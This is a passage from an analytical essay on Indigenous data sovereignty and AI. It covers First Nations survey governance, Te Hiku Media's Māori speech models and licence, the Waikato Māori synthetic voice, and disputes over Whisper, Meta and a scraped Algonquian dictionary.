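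The pandemic presumably explains part of that gap, and this survey isn't the only one with slow results. The Nunatsiavut Government (2026), which represents Inuit in Labrador, published the first findings from its part of the Inuit survey in February 2026, based on answers from 2022–23.

Outsiders can check some of the work. FNIGC publishes results through a free online tool, and a Harvard University team found the 2002–03 round technically rigorous. But anyone who wants to run a new analysis on individual answers has to go through the centre. Schnarch sees an advantage in this, because researchers who can't download the records may pay a First Nations organisation to analyse them, which gives its staff skills and income. The drawback is that sceptics need permission from the organisation whose work they doubt, whereas Ziaei could test models against Nigerian answers without asking anyone.

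### Whether self-government hides bad news

FNIGC lists "First Nation control will bias research" among the myths about OCAP. Critics worry that people who govern their own data will suppress findings that embarrass them. FNIGC replies that all research has to balance social benefit against harm, and that outside researchers have repeatedly got this balance wrong. In the 1970s, for example, researchers announced unfavourable findings about alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska, at a press conference in Philadelphia. The town suffered stigma, and its credit rating fell. FNIGC adds that accusing First Nations of bias assumes that Western researchers have some superior quality of mind.

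This is a good answer to anyone who thinks outsiders are neutral, but it doesn't show that insiders will publish findings that hurt them. The First Nations Centre, a research body that promoted OCAP, described it as a way to say "no" to research that may result in harm, and the critics fear this power to refuse.

Schnarch replies, more practically, that Statistics Canada also reviews its publications before release, partly to protect its reputation for neutrality, and nobody calls that censorship. He also suggests a "right to dissent", which would let the researchers and the First Nation each publish their own interpretation. This would address disputes over what a finding means, but it wouldn't help if one side could withhold the data.

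So far FNIGC has published many unfavourable findings. In the third round, more than a quarter of adults didn't consider their main water supply safe all year, and 37.9% of those in remote communities lived in homes needing major repairs. Other Indigenous data organisations do the same. CTV News' *Mental health top issue for northern First Nations* (2026) says Mamow Ahyamowen reported in November 2026 that mood and anxiety disorders were the top chronic conditions affecting First Nations.

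These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because findings of bad water and untreated depression help First Nations argue for federal money. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed a community's own leaders. The Quebec questionnaire asks about elder abuse. If abuse were unusually common in one community, its elders' answers would still count towards the regional figure, but outsiders couldn't use the community's own figure without its consent. The risk of concealment is therefore greatest where a finding would point to particular people. A council could reduce this risk by promising, before anyone is interviewed, to share the main results with everyone in the community.

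### What an AI developer would have to change

The survey is meant to inform health policy and planning, so using it as a standard for model behaviour would be new. FNIGC and its partners have not done any of what the right-hand column below proposes.

| Question | The Regional Health Survey | What a developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the group? | Bands, through their membership lists, and the federal government, through its registry; people living off reserve are not covered | Stop treating the country as the culture, and find another way to hear from members in cities |
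| Who chose the questions and categories? | First Nations organisations, with advice from Health Canada and some borrowed questions | Pay First Nations organisations to write questions about how AI should portray them |
| Who agreed to each use? | Individuals agreed to a health survey, and in the fourth round community leaders also had to agree | Ask again before testing a model, and separately before training one |
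| Who controls the data? | FNIGC and its regional partners | Send the model's answers to the data holder instead of downloading people's answers |
| Who can correct or withdraw the result? | First Nations reviewers can correct a draft, and the data holders can refuse further access; published figures are hard to recall | Let the data holder reject a claim that the model represents its people, and retest the model after changes |

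The fourth change is probably the easiest because FNIGC's analysts already run calculations for approved writers who don't handle the files. A developer could submit a model's answers, and the analysts could return a score for each region or, with a First Nation's consent, for that community. Keeping the survey responses private would also make it harder for the developer to train the model to pass the test.

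The existing questions would only partly help a developer, because they cover language, spirituality and traditional teachings but not whether a chatbot should retell a ceremony or say "we". A single national score would also repeat the mistake of averaging over a country, since it would merge hundreds of communities. A developer that wanted to make claims about a particular First Nation would need a larger sample there, which it ought to pay for, and permission from that nation's own government, because FNIGC looks after data and doesn't speak for each community. FNIGC also allows only non-commercial use of its published 2018 report.

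Training is much harder to reconcile with OCAP than testing. The finished model would sit on the company's servers, so even if a contract said that First Nations owned the answers, the company would possess them, which is the situation Yao warned about. The Mi'kmaq agreement works because a custodian can delete a file, but nobody can reliably delete one community's answers from a trained model. An organisation answerable to First Nations would have to hold the model as well as the data for them to keep possession in any useful sense.

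## Speech models governed by Māori organisations

In New Zealand, the broadcaster Te Hiku Media holds both the speech data and the models. It is based in Kaitāia, in the far north, and belongs collectively to five iwi: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its best-known software turns spoken Māori into text. At the University of Waikato, the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng have built a synthetic voice that speaks the dialect of Keegan's own region. Both projects are meant to keep Māori speech under Māori authority, but they differ somewhat on which Māori body should hold that authority.

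### Elders first, then everyone else

Te Hiku Media went on air in 1990 and spent decades recording elders who had grown up speaking Māori. According to its *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that set the station's digital direction. The station aims in particular to spread the Māori of its own homelands. Staff later began transcribing the archive by hand, found it very slow, and in 2018 won funding to train computers to do it.

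A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with text. Te Hiku first explained the plan to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. It also needed recordings from children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so it ran a public campaign. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced over 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person. Te Hiku also had about 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

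MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that Te Hiku told contributors it would act as guardian of the recordings, but that "you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a data scientist on the project, thought that only a Māori organisation could have managed such a campaign. This is hard to prove because nobody has tried the same campaign under a technology company's name, but Te Hiku's nearly 30 years of local radio must have helped.

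### Who decides what counts as an error

The most quoted results, 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, come from NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values*, an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, still repeated those figures in May 2026. They mean little unless we know what Te Hiku tested the software on.

Engineers usually score a recogniser by its *word error rate*, which compares the machine's transcript with a reference text:

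$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the model replaced with other words, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the reference transcript. The arithmetic is the same in any language, but someone has to choose the recordings and write the reference transcript.

In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a popular multilingual test. The Māori sentences are translated from Wikipedia, and there seem to be only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. Māori people are mentioned four times, always in relation to their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. For the "heavy" in "heavy traffic", the translator chose a word that describes physical or emotional weight.

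One speaker also misread the script, saying *haehae* (to slash) where the text has *hiahia* (to want). The speaker changed five of the 15 words that Duncan and colleagues quote from this sentence, so a recogniser that transcribed the speech exactly would have a word error rate of 33% against the script for that passage.

Te Hiku built its own test, Te Taumata, from its archive and from recordings of community gatherings. The test has 37 speakers and is divided into parts. The most important part, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, second-language learners and people who switch between Māori and English. The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser on the test has fallen from 27% for the first version to 10%, which is roughly in line with NVIDIA's figures.

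As the recogniser improved on Native Sound, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech. Duncan and colleagues considered this loss acceptable because the language community had prioritised the native sound. The recogniser also got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who judged it only by FLEURS would have rejected the version that Te Hiku preferred. In this case self-definition changed the software as well as the terms for using it.

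The choice disadvantages some members. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that second-language learners and younger first-language speakers are the largest groups and the most likely to use the technology. Te Hiku's mandate came from elders, and younger speakers might rank the priorities differently. Still, hardly anyone of the pre-1930 generation is left to record, and a recogniser that can't transcribe their speech leaves the best part of the archive inaccessible.

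Te Taumata leans towards the Māori of the far north, and 23 of its 37 speakers are men. The recordings of mixed speech have ten men and three women, because they come from gatherings where men do most of the public speaking. Data that a community collects about itself can therefore reproduce that community's rules about who speaks.

### What the Kaitiakitanga License leaves to judgment

Te Hiku publishes its terms as the Kaitiakitanga License, with a separate version for each tool. *Kaitiakitanga* is the Māori idea of guardianship, and a *kaitiaki* is a guardian.

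Under the Kaitiakitanga License for Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of any shared recording and may use it to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models, or for Māori-led research on pronunciation. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the transcription tool, people who upload recordings remain their guardians and can share them within their own organisation. They may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

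Other developers can connect their software to Te Hiku's models through the Papa Reo API, but they must first sign a legally binding agreement. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the forbidden uses: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty.

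In Rongo's terms, Te Hiku promises to use shared recordings for purposes that fit its values and that revive, preserve or promote the language. An app for Pākehā learners could qualify. Journalists often summarise the licence more narrowly, as allowing use only for the benefit of Māori people.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* allows access only to applicants whose intentions are in line with *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols, so much depends on how Te Hiku interprets them. An insurer might, for example, want to transcribe calls from customers who speak Māori. The customers could make claims in their own language, but the insurer would also acquire a searchable record of what they said. It isn't clear from the license's list of forbidden uses whether this would be allowed, so Te Hiku would have to decide.

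Te Hiku also calls the licence a "living license" that will change over time. Te Hiku can then respond to uses that nobody foresaw, but someone who shares a recording today is trusting terms that Te Hiku hasn't written yet. Rongo's terms have no clause on withdrawing a shared recording.

### Guardianship instead of ownership

A guardian holds a thing for others, including people who aren't born yet, and has a duty to pass it on, whereas an owner can normally sell it, lock it away or destroy it. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* warns that a people afraid of exploitation may hide its knowledge so well that its own members never learn it. On this view, a guardian who never shared anything would also be failing in that duty. The idea of guardianship is common well beyond Te Hiku. At an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig described information as a living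 *taonga*, or treasure, that people should steward and not own (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

In practice, Te Hiku combines guardianship with ordinary property law. It claims copyright in the text of its licence and doesn't let anyone reuse that text without approval. It also told contributors that they owned their audio, which is probably the clearest way to promise that nobody will take it from them.

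### One woman's voice for a region

Te Hiku also has a synthetic voice, and the Waikato project began as a response to its limits. University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, the plan for the project, praised that voice but called it distinctly Northern, and asked what would happen if Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own. The standard word for "listen" is *whakarongo*, but people say *hakarongo* in the Ngāpuhi dialect, *whakarono* in Tūhoe and *whakaroko* in Ngāi Tahu, according to 1News' *'What is real?* (2025). Te Mātāwai's *Maaori dialect and regional iwi variation*, a study of the Waikato-Tainui dialect, treats dialect as a matter of identity, of knowing where one is from and how one is related to others.

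Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and educator, agreed to be the speaker. Sources differ on how much she recorded. IEEE Spectrum reports that she recorded 4.5 hours of passages from books, then further sentences and rare words chosen by a Māori linguist, for a total of 7 hours and 45 minutes after cleaning. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Eley, 2026) gives about ten hours a day, or roughly 2,200 sentences, which would exceed that total in a single day. The lower figure is more credible because it comes with Eng's account of the sessions, and Eley may have been given the time spent in the studio.

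Eng trained three open-source systems on the recordings and chose Piper, which can run offline on an ordinary computer. He also gave the software rules for how Māori letters sound, because small differences in sound can change a word's meaning: *keke* is cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* means to creak.

The finished voice has a word error rate of 6.78%. This isn't comparable with Te Hiku's 10%, which measures how accurately a system transcribes human speech. Engineers usually score a synthetic voice by running its speech through a recogniser and counting the mistakes in the transcript, so the result depends partly on the recogniser. If the recogniser transcribed a correctly spoken *whakarono* as *whakarongo*, that would count as an error.

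The team also asked 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, to tell the synthetic voice from her real one, and they were right 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so listeners would score 65% if they could tell the voices apart in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest.

Google paid for much of this. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), the company unexpectedly offered Keegan a substantial gift, of an undisclosed amount, for work on responsible Māori language technology. Keegan says the gift came with no conditions or claim to ownership and let him pay Katipa fairly.

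In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months, but in February 2026 it was still in testing. By May 2026 it was ready, but Keegan had chosen not to release it publicly while he discussed its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa.

According to 1News, the tool can also take a spoken question, get an answer in Māori from other systems, including AI, and read it aloud. An outside company's model could therefore supply the words for a voice under iwi guardianship. Keegan complains that chatbots give one answer to questions on which Māori accept several, such as whether the rising of Matariki or of Puanga marks the new year. A wrong or narrow answer could be more persuasive in a familiar local voice. Keegan says the next step is to regain control of what AI tools say in Māori.

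### Broadcaster, iwi or nation

Te Hiku can act quickly because the same organisation collects the speech, trains the models and decides who may use them. Its trustees represent the five iwi, so those iwi can hold it to account. But the campaign was public, so some of the 2,500 readers presumably belonged to other iwi, which can't hold Te Hiku to account in this way.

Placing guardianship with the iwi puts the decision closer to the people whose dialect it is, but it is slower because three bodies have to agree. Keegan described the talks as unfinished in September 2025. The Waikato confederation also includes 33 iwi and *hapū* (smaller kin groups), one of which, Ngāti Tiipa, worked with the research programme Tikanga in Technology. A hapū could reasonably ask why the confederation should represent it in decisions about its own members' speech.

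Katipa's position is awkward because people who know her can recognise her in the voice. Keegan told 1News that under the law the speaker gives up her right to the voice, but he told IEEE Spectrum that the law treats it as hers. In his account of the Māori view, the voice belongs to a community, and protecting it is less for her sake than for her children and later generations. But if Katipa came to dislike something her voice was being used to say and the three iwi wanted to continue, it isn't clear who would prevail. The argument from respect supports at least letting her stop new uses, because listeners would take her to be the speaker.

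Google Maps offers a national alternative, a voice that speaks English with a New Zealand accent and pronounces Māori place names properly. Google announced it in July 2026, according to Tukaki (2026) in *#tereo*. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission, a public body, as the first guardian of the list of Māori words, with a wider group of custodians to follow. It doesn't extend that guardianship to the voice model. The new voice is still a big improvement for drivers. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said that accepting 50% accuracy as a benchmark was "just unacceptable".

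Whether to build for each iwi or for Māori as a whole probably depends on the product. A speech recogniser has to work for speakers from every region, so it gains from pooling recordings across the country. One trained only on Far North speakers would fail for a caller from Tūhoe. A synthetic voice has to sound like a person from a particular place, and eight hours of recordings from one speaker can be enough. Keegan also hopes for a separate large language model for each iwi, such as Maniapoto or Tūhoe. That will be much harder, because a language model needs far more text than a voice needs speech, and each iwi has less text than Māori do together.

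| Question | Te Hiku's recogniser | The Waikato voice |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the group? | Five iwi own the station, but the public campaign went wider | The researchers chose a regional dialect, and the speaker's ties determine which iwi they consult |
| Who chose the questions and categories? | Te Hiku's language experts, under a mandate from elders | The researchers, with a Māori linguist's lists of words and sentences |
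| Who agreed to each use? | Elders backed the project and contributors gave recordings under the licence; Te Hiku decides on later uses | The speaker consented; the iwi were still discussing terms in May 2026 |
| Who controls the data? | Te Hiku | The researchers, until the iwi take over |
| Who can correct or withdraw the result? | Te Hiku can retrain the model or refuse access | Unsettled, though the researchers could still withhold the voice |

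### Whether restrictive licences slow research

Te Hiku Media's restrictions do slow some research. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that a small team can't respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them, so other researchers may never get a reply. The ban on using the transcription tool to build Māori datasets also applies to other iwi. A group that wanted to follow Keegan's example would need a separate agreement or another way to transcribe its recordings.

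Research does continue by agreement, although known partnerships don't show how many projects never started. The University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) describes a pronunciation tool that the university is developing with Te Hiku. The public broadcaster RNZ and the national sound and film archive have worked with Te Hiku on transcription in Māori and English. A government lab made the licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

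Te Hiku also keeps Te Taumata private to protect the language community's sovereignty, so outsiders can't check the 10% figure. Te Hiku could keep the test private and still answer sceptics by scoring their models itself, as a First Nations data holder could score a chatbot.

Critics can fairly point out that both projects use software that others gave away, while Te Hiku restricts its own. Te Hiku replies in its licence that most Māori lack the resources to profit from public goods, so opening everything would mainly help those who already have the computers and engineers. This is a good reason to charge or refuse a large company, but a weaker reason to make a poor student in another iwi ask permission.

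### Money and machines from outside

*Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a set of slides from Te Hiku, lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements. New Zealand's business ministry paid for the benchmark work. The Waikato voice began with Google's gift, and Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated a year of hosting and computing power. None of these funders is reported to have a veto over the data, but any of them could stop its support. Keegan says that Māori can't rely on a large international company to save their language.

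Small models reduce this dependence. Te Hiku's bilingual recogniser has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as OpenAI's Whisper, and Piper doesn't need a data centre. Training still takes specialised chips and skilled staff, but an iwi could run a trained voice model cheaply for years.

### Whether anyone can enforce the licence

A contract doesn't bind a company that copies recordings from a website without signing it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, as Kukutai points out, so a Māori organisation would have to rely on ordinary copyright to fight such a company. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes a difficulty with relying on copyright. The organisation began designing licences for traditional knowledge in 2008, but found that communities' most pressing problem was material whose copyright they didn't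 hold. Te Hiku is better placed because it made many of its recordings itself.

The agreement's strongest protection is that Te Hiku can refuse service to a user who breaks it, provided that someone notices. A customer who quietly trained a model on the transcripts would be hard to catch. The three iwi face a harder choice with the Waikato voice. Letting people download it and run it offline would free the iwi from relying on a hosting company, but no guardian could then switch it off. The iwi therefore have good reason to settle the terms before anyone releases the voice.

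## General-purpose models trained on data taken from the web

Te Hiku Media can refuse companies access to the speech recogniser it built, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from making one that also transcribes Māori. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI labelled 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku had gathered in its public campaign. Anyone can download the model, but OpenAI has kept the recordings private.

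### Te Hiku's objections to Whisper

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) gave Te Hiku's response to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They granted that a single model able to transcribe many languages is ground-breaking, but complained that the press had argued about image generators and hardly noticed Whisper. Their main questions, which the programmer Willison (2023) picked out when he linked to the post, were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result to everyone.

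Making the model more accurate wouldn't settle any of these questions. According to a summary on the website Best of AI, Te Hiku trained Whisper further on its own recordings and got much better transcripts, with punctuation, but said it still wouldn't use such a model in production. Te Hiku has a competing product, so it has an interest in refusing. But its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told a reporter for Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that it had also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He thought generative AI could help to revive Indigenous languages, and said that Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori.

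The figure of 1,381 hours may be too high. OpenAI's paper on Whisper found that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English speech that software had mislabelled, and the same could have happened with Māori. Te Hiku can't check this or find out whether its own broadcasts are among the recordings.

OpenAI didn't respond when Context asked for comment in 2023. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori to clarify how their data could be used, then retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings and releasing it again. Someone who helped host the model pointed out that only OpenAI had the data. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku said that Te Hiku wanted to know what the recordings were and how OpenAI had obtained them, and wasn't asking for access to them.

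OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered. Its third version of Whisper, released in November 2023, still transcribes Māori. OpenAI trained it on a million hours of audio with transcripts from the web and four million more that the second version had transcribed, so the training data could have included any mistakes the second version made in Māori.

### Sentences taken from a dictionary

OpenAI trained Whisper without asking Māori, whereas researchers in a Canadian case asked, were refused, and went ahead anyway. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project supports a dozen online dictionaries built by linguists and Indigenous editors. In March 2023, some students wrote to ask for the full database of one language for a machine translation project. Their supervisor, a computer scientist, had already tried to recruit Indigenous organisations and scholars who work on the language, but they had said they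 weren't interested in machine translation at the moment.

The dictionary's editors told the students that they needed the language group's permission. The team copied all the dictionary's trilingual example sentences anyway, although the website doesn't offer them to the public as a set. In October, with one of the dictionary's Indigenous editors in the audience, the team presented its experiments at a conference and described them as a collaboration with the Indigenous group.

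The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors then signed a joint letter, the demand for deletion that *IKTRACE* mentions. They asked the team to delete the sentences from every repository, corpus and backup, and to stop calling the work a collaboration. The signatories had no way to check that every copy was gone. The project hasn't named the professor or the language, so outsiders can't ask for the other side's account.

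That summer, a team of European linguists properly requested the project's verb guides and worked out a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP. The Indigenous group refused because of what the computer scientists had done, so the linguists left Algonquian languages out of their study. The project has since put a notice on its dictionaries that prohibits all data mining. A first draft prohibited it only "without permission", but the staff realised they had no time to handle the requests.

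Meta did something similar on a larger scale when it built text-to-speech models for more than a thousand languages, including four Indigenous languages of Canada. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), a statement written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, reports that Meta scraped recordings for those four languages from Faith Comes By Hearing, a Christian organisation, in apparent violation of the organisation's terms. Meta released the models without the knowledge of the people whose voices it had used, and reported in its own paper that it hadn't consulted speakers or communities. Other developers can now build on the models under an open licence.

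A developer can reply that people put this material online for anyone to read or hear, and that a machine learning from it does no more than a diligent student. This argument has some force for an encyclopedia article but much less for a synthetic voice, because a student who listens to a Bible reading doesn't learn to speak in the reader's voice. It fails for the dictionary because the people responsible for it had said no to such use.

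| Question | Māori speech in Whisper | The Algonquian dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the group? | OpenAI, by attaching a language label to recordings | The language group and the dictionary's editors |
| Who chose the questions and categories? | OpenAI chose the languages, the tasks and the tests | The editors chose the sentences; the computer scientists chose the task |
| Who agreed to each use? | No Māori organisation is known to have agreed | The language group had not agreed |
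| Who controls the data? | OpenAI | The project, apart from the copies that the team made |
| Who can correct or withdraw the result? | OpenAI can change later versions but can't recall copies of this one | The editors can demand deletion but can't verify it |

### What can still change after training

Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, because training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, rather than storing the recording as a file. Deletion does keep the recording out of the next model's training data, provided that the developer hasn't kept another copy. Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues propose rules for when the hosts of large datasets should remove material, and a procedure for requesting it, in *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources*. Two of the four could act on the proposal because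 they work at Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many developers train on.

Website owners can also turn crawlers away before they copy anything. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published instructions for keeping a site out of their training data. But each site has to opt out separately, and a people's stories may be on the website of a museum that doesn't know about the instructions. In 2024, OpenAI announced a tool that would let creators say whether the company could train on their works, but it missed its 2025 deadline for releasing the tool.

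Retraining without the disputed data is the only method certain to remove its influence, but it is also the most expensive. The Māori recordings made up about 0.2% of Whisper's training hours. Leaving them out from the start would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, but removing them afterwards means repeating the other 99.8% of the work. Even after retraining, people who had downloaded the old version could keep using it.

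*Unlearning* is a cheaper substitute. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that it performs worse on chosen material and about as well on everything else. The technique is still mostly confined to research, and it works only if somebody can supply the material. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of new training can bring back what a model seemed to have lost, so a community should treat a promise of unlearning as a promise to suppress material rather than delete it.

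Whisper allows a simpler kind of suppression. Before transcribing, it predicts a marker for the language being spoken. The person who replied to mmitchell suggested setting the log probability of the Māori marker to minus infinity, so that the model never chooses it. Anyone running Whisper can add this block, but others can still run copies without it. The block would also prevent Māori who want to use the model from transcribing speech in their language, which Whisper would try to write down as some other language.

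The Traditional Knowledge Labels in archive catalogues could also warn AI developers before they train a model on the material, but only if a label travels with the file and the developer's software reads it. A scraper that keeps only a page's text will usually lose the label, and there is little public sign that the large AI developers' training software checks for one.

The most promising way for a model to describe a community is to answer from a source that the community controls. When a user asks about the community, the system searches a collection that the community maintains, gives the model the relevant passages, and tells it to answer from them and name the source. If the community revises a passage, the model's answers can change the same day without retraining. The model may still mix in what it learned elsewhere. The passages also pass through the developer's computers, so the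 community needs a contract that stops the developer from keeping them.

Some First Nations are turning to AI that the community curates and controls, according to CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026). *IKTRACE* is an early step towards letting other systems rely on sources a community has approved. Its developers drew up nine categories of knowledge with Inuit partners and used software to search 417 documents (about 31,000 pages) on the Canadian Arctic. In one test, three researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities assessed 105 of the extracts it found. They thought that 78% would be useful to a community and that the software had put 65% in the right category. Community members have yet to check the results, so for now the collection is a well-organised set of academic writing about them.

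A model can also decline a question or refer the user to the people's own website. This suits knowledge that only some members may hold, such as the details of an initiation. But the developer needs to know which topics are restricted, and outsiders who saw a list of them would learn what to look for. A people could give the developer a broad category instead and accept that the model will refuse some harmless questions too.

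Finally, a community can write guidance for a model or test it. Te Hiku ran Whisper and Meta's recogniser on its private benchmark, so it knows how well they transcribe elders born before 1930. Neither company could have learned this from the usual tests. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) argue in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that leadership from the language community makes bias, surveillance and bad data less likely. A test shows a developer what to fix, but it doesn't oblige them to fix it or withdraw the model.

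Most of these methods leave the final decision with the developer. The exception is a source that the community hosts, because the community can switch it off, although the developer decides whether to consult it.

### If a people withdraws its own texts

Suppose a model's information about a people comes from 1,000 web pages, 100 written by members and 900 by missionaries, officials, anthropologists and tourists. If the people has its own 100 pages removed, the model can still describe the people from the other 900, but outsiders now supply all of its information instead of 90%. This is the withholding problem, the second half of the "paradox of participation" that Cardona-Rivera and colleagues described.

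*IKTRACE* notes that Indigenous knowledge online often exists only in limited forms created by people outside the community. Even researchers with close ties to a people struggle to find much else. When a team at the University of Waikato gathered text for a Māori language model, its sources included the Bible in Māori, the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about iwi, old newspapers and parliamentary debates. Māori wrote or spoke some of this text, but a model trained only on scripture and parliamentary debates would give a distorted picture of Māori life.

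Models can also learn from poor material when better sources block crawlers. In 2023 a social service in Quebec's prisons was found to have mistaken the Algonquian project's script converter for a translator. It had converted French sentences into the syllabic characters used for Cree and taken the result for Cree. If a crawler collected such a text, a model could learn it as Cree too, and a dictionary that blocks crawlers couldn't correct the error. Pine describes AI-generated vocabulary books for Indigenous languages, sold on Amazon and similar sites, that are full of false information and credited to authors who don't exist. False information does more damage to a language with a handful of fluent speakers, because a learner may have nobody to ask.

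Control of data can therefore defeat self-definition, at least for ordinary description by a general chatbot. But how much a people loses by withdrawing its pages depends on how much those pages influenced the model. In the example, if the model gave every page equal weight, members had a tenth of the influence, and the developer would have had to count each of their pages nine times to give them an equal share. Without that adjustment, members who leave their texts in the training data contribute to a description based mostly on what others wrote.

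A community may reasonably prefer a chatbot's false account of a secret subject, such as a ceremony, to a true one, because members can deny a false account but can't make people forget a true one. In the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine (2026), two researchers at the United Nations University argue that people should share some knowledge only under community protocols and leave some undigitised.

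Withholding data is more effective at preventing outsiders from imitating a people's speech than from describing the people. Outsiders can write a description without the people's help, but they need recordings of its speakers to imitate its dialect convincingly. A people that withholds its recordings therefore has real control over whether its speech is imitated, unless an organization such as Faith Comes By Hearing has already published other recordings.

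A people can offer its own description of itself for models to use while keeping other material private. The Havasupai, for example, could write twenty pages about themselves, invite every developer to train on or quote those pages, and still refuse access to recordings of their elders. Developers would have to give those pages more weight than a travel blog, and nothing requires them to. But if a people can only refuse access, models will describe it using outsiders' accounts, so data governance best supports self-definition when it lets a people supply an account as well as withhold one.

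### What the law adds

Copyright is the law developers worry about most, but it suits this problem badly. It protects a particular expression by an identifiable author for a limited time, commonly the author's life plus 50 or 70 years. A story that a people has told for centuries has no identifiable author, and any copyright term would have expired long ago. Copyright also doesn't cover a language, a custom or a fact. When someone records an elder, the rights in the recording often belong to whoever made it. For the same reason, Faith Comes By Hearing may have a better claim against Meta than the people who read for its recordings.

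In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office qualified, so an oral tradition could not, however much of it was in the training data. Tribal law is more suitable, but Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Context that American tribes can restrict data collection only on their reservations. He also said that companies have no legal duty to pay a community for its data.

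In New Zealand the question reached the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates whether the Crown has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs. The case, Wai 2522, was about the CPTPP, a trade agreement among eleven Pacific countries. The agreement's chapter on electronic commerce generally requires governments to let businesses move data across borders and restricts when governments can require local storage. A law requiring companies to keep Māori data in New Zealand could conflict with those rules unless an exception applied. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Wai 2522 E-Commerce Report* says the Tribunal concentrated on four articles of the chapter.

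The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) found that the risks to Māori were significant and that the Crown had breached the Treaty, because relying on the agreement's exceptions fell short of its duty to actively protect Māori interests. The Tribunal held that because *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge) is at the heart of Māori identity, the Crown can't readily weigh it against trade objectives or decide alone how to protect it. It added that Māori can't decide this alone either, and that the two sides have to work out the right level of protection in good faith.

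The finding supports the argument from respect more than it protects anyone's data. The Tribunal made no recommendations, largely because the government's position had changed since the inquiry began in 2016 and other talks were under way. It declined to recommend suspending further negotiations on electronic commerce. Its findings concern the Crown, so they place no duty on OpenAI, which released Whisper ten months later.

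In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a patent treaty that has limited relevance here. An applicant whose invention is based on a plant or other genetic resource must disclose where the resource came from, and an applicant who relied on traditional knowledge about the resource must name the people who provided that knowledge. The treaty doesn't cover songs, stories, recordings of speech, or human genetic material such as the Havasupai blood samples. It binds only the parties that join, and takes effect only once fifteen have done so.

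The treaty also has a gap that AI could widen. A patent applicant who doesn't know where the knowledge behind an invention came from can declare that they don't know. Suppose a chemist asks a chatbot for plants that reduce inflammation, and the chatbot suggests one from a people's healing texts in its training data without naming the source. If the chemist patents a compound from the plant, the patent may never mention the people whose remedy it was.

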